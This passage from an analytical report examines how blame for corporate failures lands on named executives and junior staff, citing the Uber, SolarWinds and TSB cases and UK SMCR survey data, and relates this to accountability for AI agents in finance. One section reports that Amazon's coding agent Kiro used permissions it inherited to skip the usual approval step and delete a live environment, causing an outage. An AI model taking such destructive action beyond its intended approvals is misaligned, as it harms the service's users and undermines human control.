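In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, led the team that paid them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had given evidence to the commission ten days before he heard about the new one. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to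 three years of probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Evidence at the trial showed that Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, had known about the payment. The judge asked why prosecutors had not charged him. Uber itself avoided prosecution by admitting the cover-up and cooperating. Sullivan can fairly complain that others escaped prosecution, but the jury convicted him for choosing to hide the breach, and nobody prosecuted him for failing to prevent it.

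Brown has a stronger claim to unfair treatment. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds software updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and Brown, but not the chief executive, for allegedly misleading investors about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, leaving mainly those about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, and Brown paid no penalty.

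The legal process can be a severe punishment for an executive even when it ends without a penalty. The SEC never proved that Brown had done anything wrong, but he spent two years defending himself. In the Wells Fargo case, investigations and litigation disrupted Russ Anderson's life for about nine years before she settled without paying a penalty.

Security chiefs can warn about a weakness, but they often don't control the budget for fixing it or decide when a product goes on sale. If a bank made its security chief the owner of a refund agent that the chief operating officer runs, it would create the same problem as having a dedicated senior manager for AI. Even an owner with the right powers would benefit from a record of any requests for staff or testing that the chief executive refused.

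### Amazon's coding agent

In December 2025, a cost-tracking service run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused the outage. According to PC Gamer, the newspaper's sources described a 13-hour interruption that began when the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. But Gizmodo reports that the engineer using it had broader permissions than lower-ranking staff, and that the agent inherited them, so it could go ahead without approval.

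Amazon blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage affected a single service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. It also introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Amazon has a point, because an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment without an agent. But "user error" covers both the engineer who let Kiro work alone and whoever set up the permissions. According to The Stack, Amazon said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. If the engineer did not know this, the people who managed access were better placed to prevent the outage. A senior employee told the Financial Times that two recent outages involving AI agents had been "entirely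 foreseeable". If that is true, managers are even more responsible.

In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, cloud-cost analyst Quinn (2026) accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool. Amazon did not name the engineer or announce any punishment, so the case involves public blame but no known discipline.

Peer review could prevent a repeat, since a second engineer would probably question a request to delete a live environment. But The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered agents. If engineers had to approve hundreds of routine changes, they could end up like the refund reviewers. Blocking agents from deleting live environments would not depend on anyone's attention.

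A similar dispute followed a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, one of which lasted six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied adding any approval requirement. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. It also admitted that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

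Internal documents complicate Amazon's account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference beforehand. Treadwell also reportedly wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. The reported sign-off rule, if it existed, would have made senior engineers the new reviewers. Treadwell would have become a named owner only if Amazon had also held him accountable for the tools, the permissions and the time allowed for each review.

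### Failures that did not happen

A collection of cases could make liability look useless even if it worked well, because regulators and prosecutors publish files only on failures that happened. Suppose 100 banks launch refund agents and the fear of liability persuades 20 owners to fix a serious fault before launch. If five of the other 80 banks then have a scandal, the public record will include the five careless owners but not the 20 who fixed the fault.

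Hindsight also makes prevention look easier than it was. Abarca's four questions seem obvious now, but he had to choose them from all the questions he could have asked about what might go wrong in a huge programme. Public records are also incomplete for junior staff, because a company can dismiss a reviewer without anyone outside hearing about it. These cases can show how blame moves through an organisation, but not how often the wrong person is blamed or how much harm named owners prevent.

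| Case | Who could have prevented the harm | Consequences for individuals | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSB migration | Abarca, other executives, the board and SABIS | Abarca paid £81,620 | Almost 5 years |
| Wells Fargo accounts | Leaders who set the sales targets, and staff who committed fraud | More than 5,300 employees lost their jobs, and executives later lost pay and faced fines or bans | About 14 years from the first known dismissals to the board's action against Tolstedt |
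| Tempe crash | Uber's managers and the safety driver | The driver received three years of probation | Just over 5 years |
| Uber data breach cover-up | Sullivan and Kalanick | Sullivan received probation and a $50,000 fine | About 6½ years |
| SolarWinds | The company's leaders and security staff, to an extent that no court decided | Brown faced two years of litigation but no penalty | Almost 5 years from the discovery of the hack |
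| Amazon's December outage | Whoever set the permissions, and possibly the engineer | Amazon publicly blamed user error but announced no punishment | About 2 months |

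## What surveys and company data show about the regimes' effects

Published cases cover only failures that came to light, so researchers also have to study firms where nothing went wrong to learn whether named ownership makes firms safer. Regulators and academics have asked people in such firms for their opinions, which are mostly favourable. Measuring what firms did is harder, and one of the clearest attempts is a study of New England banks in the 1870s.

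### What firms told the PRA

In early 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. At each firm, the senior manager who oversaw the introduction of the SMCR answered one part, and the department that ran it answered the other. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the departments thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. A smaller share of the senior managers, 83%, reported better working practices in their own job and among their immediate colleagues.

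Both groups had reasons to answer favourably, because they were answering the regulator that supervised them, and a senior manager who called the regime useless would have been criticising their own work. The PRA itself advised caution in interpreting a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that the sample was less than 10% of the PRA's 1,500 firms. Reid's own interviewees asked to stay anonymous because the subject was sensitive. The sample size matters less than the possible bias, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 if they answer frankly.

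The PRA heard a strong message that firms did not want significant changes to the regime, although those that resented it could have used the survey to ask for lighter rules. About 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers between managers, and 71% said it had improved their culture. The handover figure deserves more weight because a firm can compare its handover notes with older ones.

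The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, surveyed ordinary employees, who had less reason to please the regulator. Each year it asked staff at its member firms whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016, when the SMCR began, to 66% in 2019. But the group of employees surveyed grew over those years, and the survey didn't compare them with staff outside the regime, so something other than the regime may explain the rise.

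### Praise in 2020, complaints in 2025

In the PRA's survey, 86% of firms said that certification was mostly or always effective at improving conduct below senior manager level. Five years later, the Treasury asked whether to remove certification from the Act, and a significant majority of respondents said yes. The Treasury reports that they saw a lot of administrative work and no clear evidence that certification improved accountability or consumer protection.

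The two groups of respondents were different, and so were the questions. The PRA asked whether certification worked, while the Treasury asked about removing it, when the government had already committed to reducing the burden of regulation. Firms pay for the annual assessments, which gave them a reason to criticise. The Treasury received only 58 responses, including some from consumer representatives and members of the public, and because respondents chose whether to reply, they are not a representative sample of the industry.

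A firm could honestly have given both answers if it believed that certification improved conduct but cost too much. The government concluded from ten years of experience, including an earlier call for evidence in 2023, that several statutory requirements did not further improve governance or conduct. Respondents can say whether they agree, but their opinions can't establish whether misconduct will rise once firms stop issuing certificates.

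Respondents who saw little risk in the change argued that senior managers would still be accountable. So even firms that wanted less paperwork treated the named executive as a safeguard worth keeping.

### Executives in Australian banks

Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, studied the forerunner of Australia's Financial Accountability Regime. They combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations, with accountable executives and people who reported to them. They found that the regime increased executives' "felt accountability", their sense that they would have to answer for what happened. They also found more diligent, deliberate thinking, as the laboratory experiments on accountability would predict.

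The interviews were confidential, and Sheedy describes the interviewees as executives in risk, compliance and assurance. They see how other executives behave, so they were not only assessing themselves. But a law that makes their colleagues take risk seriously also gives them more influence inside the bank, so they have a reason to favor it.

In early results, Sheedy reported that executives registered under the regime felt the most accountable, and that felt accountability had no association with excessive work stress. Stress was more common among executives who saw a gap between the culture their firm advertised and the one it practised. These are correlations, and any executives who could not stand the pressure may already have left.

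The reported change in behaviour did not depend on anyone having been punished. In early 2021, Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh noted in *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* that the Australian regulator APRA had not yet taken enforcement action under the regime. They also mentioned concerns that the regime's design might make it hard to enforce. The law relied mainly on boards to hold executives to account. At Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, the chief executive and the chairman had left after a money-laundering scandal.

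This suggests that a clear responsibility can make executives more careful before a regulator fines anyone, which is encouraging for named ownership. But the executives were also new to the regime, and they may conclude that they have little to fear if years pass without an enforcement case.

### Bankers who married before and after a new law

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) avoids biased answers by using banks' records to study whether banks take more risk when their managers have less to lose. Comparing cautious and reckless banks would not have answered this, because cautious people might choose jobs with more liability.

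Marriage law provided a better comparison. Traditionally, much of a woman's property passed to her husband when she married, so his creditors could take it. New laws in New England protected a wife's property from her husband's debts, but only for couples who married after the law took effect. Suppose two bank managers each had $10,000 of their own and a wife with another $10,000. If their banks collapsed and creditors pursued them, the manager who married before the law could lose $20,000, while the one who married after it could lose only $10,000.

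Koudijs and his co-authors followed banks from 1867 to 1880, which included the long depression of 1873 to 1878. Banks whose managers had married after a law took effect borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression.

The effects were greatest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Age alone would not easily explain that, although bankers who married later may have been younger, and young managers may take more risk regardless of the law. The pattern also fits Shavell's argument that people take less care when a possible loss exceeds what they can be made to pay.

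*Shareholder liability and bank failure* (2021), a related study of bank owners, compares about 4,200 banks in neighbouring US states during the Great Depression. In some states shareholders could lose only their investment (limited liability), and in others they could have to pay more. Banks with limited liability got into distress 29% more often. The result held when the researchers used nationally regulated banks, which faced the same rules in every state, to allow for local differences.

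Both studies support the claim that personal liability produces more care. They are weaker evidence about the SMCR, because the bankers' liability followed automatically from the bank's debts. A New England banker could not protect his house by showing that he had held monthly meetings and kept good minutes. He also risked losing most of what his household owned, whereas Carlos Abarca's fine over the TSB migration was about a tenth of one year's income.

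### Comparing firms before and after the SMCR

The government introduced the SMCR in stages, which would allow a similar test. Banks joined in March 2016, but most firms that only the FCA supervises, such as asset managers, did not join until December 2019. Researchers could compare how upheld complaints or serious control failures changed in the two groups between those dates. Insurers would be a poor comparison because an interim version of the regime already covered their senior staff. Banks also went through other reforms in those years, so it would be difficult to separate the SMCR's effects from theirs.

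Between 2014 and 2018, a period spanning the SMCR's start in 2016, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to cut the variable pay of someone responsible. If the SMCR had made executives bear more of the consequences of failure, these cuts might have become larger or more frequent after 2016, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had this effect. Firms may already have been making such cuts under bonus rules that predated the SMCR by some years, or they may have recorded who was responsible without changing how they treated that person's pay.

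### How often regulators act against individuals

Early enforcement numbers were low. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* gives figures that the consultancy Bovill obtained through a freedom of information request. Between March 2016 and September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations under the SMCR, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and its completed cases mostly concerned breaches of the older rules.

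Some of this is because cases are slow (the PRA took almost five years to fine Abarca), but that explanation is less convincing now that the regime is ten years old. At the end of March 2026 the FCA was investigating 108 firms and 218 people, according to AML Intelligence, a publication on financial crime. Not all of the 218 are senior managers, because the FCA also investigates people such as insider dealers and unauthorised traders. The table adds figures from Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* and the law firm Pinsent Masons.

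| FCA enforcement | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Open operations at the end of the year | 130 | 127 |
| Total outcomes | 42 | 47 |
| Criminal convictions | 5 | 17 |
| Final notices, which record formal decisions such as fines and bans | 37 | 30 |
| Fines on firms | 16 | 7 |
| Closed operations in which the FCA had taken action | 34 | 20 |

The total number of outcomes rose only because of the criminal convictions. Final notices, the kind of outcome Abarca received from the PRA, fell by almost a fifth.

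AML Intelligence reports that new cases solely against individuals make up fewer than 1% of the total. But Howard Kennedy's *FCA Enforcement Watch*, which covers the first issue of an FCA bulletin about its investigations, reports that six of 23 new matters centred on individuals. The counts may cover different periods, and a case that centres on one person can also include their firm. The FCA highlighted investigations into individuals for suspected fraud, false information and misappropriation, and for failures of personal oversight. Only the oversight failures would resemble the case against a chief operating officer who ignored problems with a refund agent.

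### Weak deterrence or successful prevention

Critics read these numbers as a sign that executives have little to fear. The PRA counted about 7,850 senior management roles in 2020. Even if all 26 people it had investigated were senior managers, that would be about one for every 300 roles over nearly five years, or 0.3%. Better testing on the refund desk was worthwhile for the owner only if it cut the owner's risk of a fine like Abarca's by more than 3.7 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is only 0.3% to begin with.

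But most of those 7,850 role-holders never had a serious breach in their area, and what matters to a careless executive is the chance of punishment after a breach. If 5% of the roles, or about 390, had a serious breach, 26 investigations would equal nearly 7% of that number. If 1% did, the figure would be about a third. The number of investigations is weak evidence about deterrence unless we also know how many failures could have led to one.

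The other view is that regulators prevent harm before a case is necessary. The PRA describes the SMCR as mainly a tool for supervision. After meeting a bank, PRA supervisors increasingly write to ask which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. In a 2019 internal survey, about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Vetting can also prevent harm. Firms withdrew 98 applications for senior roles in the year to September 2020. Some of those candidates may have been unsuitable, and enforcement figures would not include them. Pinsent Masons describes most of the FCA's enforcement work as intervening early to identify harm and have firms correct it.

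Supervisors were assessing their own tool, so their answers need the same caution as the firms'. It is still fairly plausible that supervision prevents failures. A supervisor who knows that the chief operating officer is responsible for the refund agent can ask that officer every few months how many errors the reviewers catch. It is less plausible that fear of a fine prevents failures, because fines are rare and come years after the failure. Settling the question would require knowing how often regulators investigated the responsible executive after a serious failure. If they usually did, a small number of cases could be a sign of success.

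### Extra records, extra caution and junior staff

Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the SMCR had made the industry more risk-averse, and smaller firms were slightly more likely to say so. Some blamed this partly on not knowing what documents the regulator expected. This fits the theoretical prediction that liable executives will pay for paperwork, although the survey recorded firms' opinions about the industry and didn't count hours or documents. Firms also had reason to emphasise burdens the PRA could reduce.

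The survey did not separate good caution from bad. A risk-averse executive might delay launching an AI refund agent until someone has tested it on old claims or, for their own protection, make a reviewer sign every refund. Of the firms surveyed, 93% thought people at the right level were making decisions, and most of the rest saw a tendency to pass decisions too far up. These are the firms' own views, but they are some evidence against the idea that nervous executives push decisions down to junior staff.

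Caution may also affect who takes these jobs. Most firms (83%) said the SMCR had not made any senior role hard to fill, but a few mentioned trouble recruiting for the Chief Operations and Chief Risk functions because the responsibilities were so broad. Executives in these two roles are among the most likely to answer for an AI agent, and the added responsibility could make recruitment harder.

Disciplinary reports are the closest available evidence of who gets blamed inside firms. In about four and a half years to October 2020, the PRA received 16 notifications of Conduct Rule breaches by senior managers and 104 of breaches by certified staff. Certified staff probably outnumbered senior management roles by more than 6.5 to one. If so, they were less likely than senior managers to be reported. The PRA thought the totals looked modest for both groups, so firms may have handled some cases without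 reporting them.

A single finding can do lasting damage to someone's career. References for senior and certified jobs cover the previous six years, and firms told the PRA they were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference included an adverse comment. The PRA thought it should check whether firms were using references in an unnecessarily punitive way. If the bank gave the head of retail operations a written warning over the refund desk, the warning could affect that person's career long after the bank had fixed the problem.

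In Australia, Sheedy's *Before the horse has bolted* argued that staff copy their executives' greater diligence, and that repeated behaviour becomes the culture. On the refund desk, reviewers might feel free to stop and question a doubtful claim, or they might have another form to complete in the same two minutes. Neither the interviews nor the disciplinary figures compare how firms treated junior staff before and after an executive became accountable, so they don't test whether making an executive accountable takes blame off reviewers.

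### How UK financial firms oversee their AI agents

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank and the FCA. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full version, which included the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

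| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, except that some actions need human approval | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The refund agent belongs in the third row, so about 23 firms had something that used approval in a comparable way. Its task would be unusual, because no more than 9% of firms were using agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Much of the argument about who should answer for such agents therefore concerns systems that most of these firms have not yet built, so they have time to set up the controls first.

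In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms had an accountable person for their overall approach to AI, and 72% said their executive leadership was accountable for individual uses, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). But most firms listed three or more accountable people or bodies. This can be sensible if each has a separate job, such as running the refund desk or validating the model. But if one of the bodies is a committee that approved the agent, managers could blame the collective decision, an excuse that Parliament created the SMCR to remove.

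In 2026, 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews. More than 40% therefore had a policy without ongoing monitoring. That may be acceptable for a tool that summarises meetings, but it would be hard to defend for an agent that approves refunds, because its owner would learn about a fault from customers' complaints.

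Dependence on suppliers makes the gap more serious. Other companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% in 2024. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. In 2023, the PRA fined Abarca for relying on a supplier's assurance without challenging it enough.

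These answers deserve some trust because they are unflattering and the firms gave them to their own regulators. The truth could be worse, since firms with weak controls may have been less willing to complete the full survey. The figures cannot show how carefully the firms would have behaved without the SMCR, but they do show that independent testing of suppliers' AI is still not routine after a decade in which regulators could fine a named executive for neglecting it.
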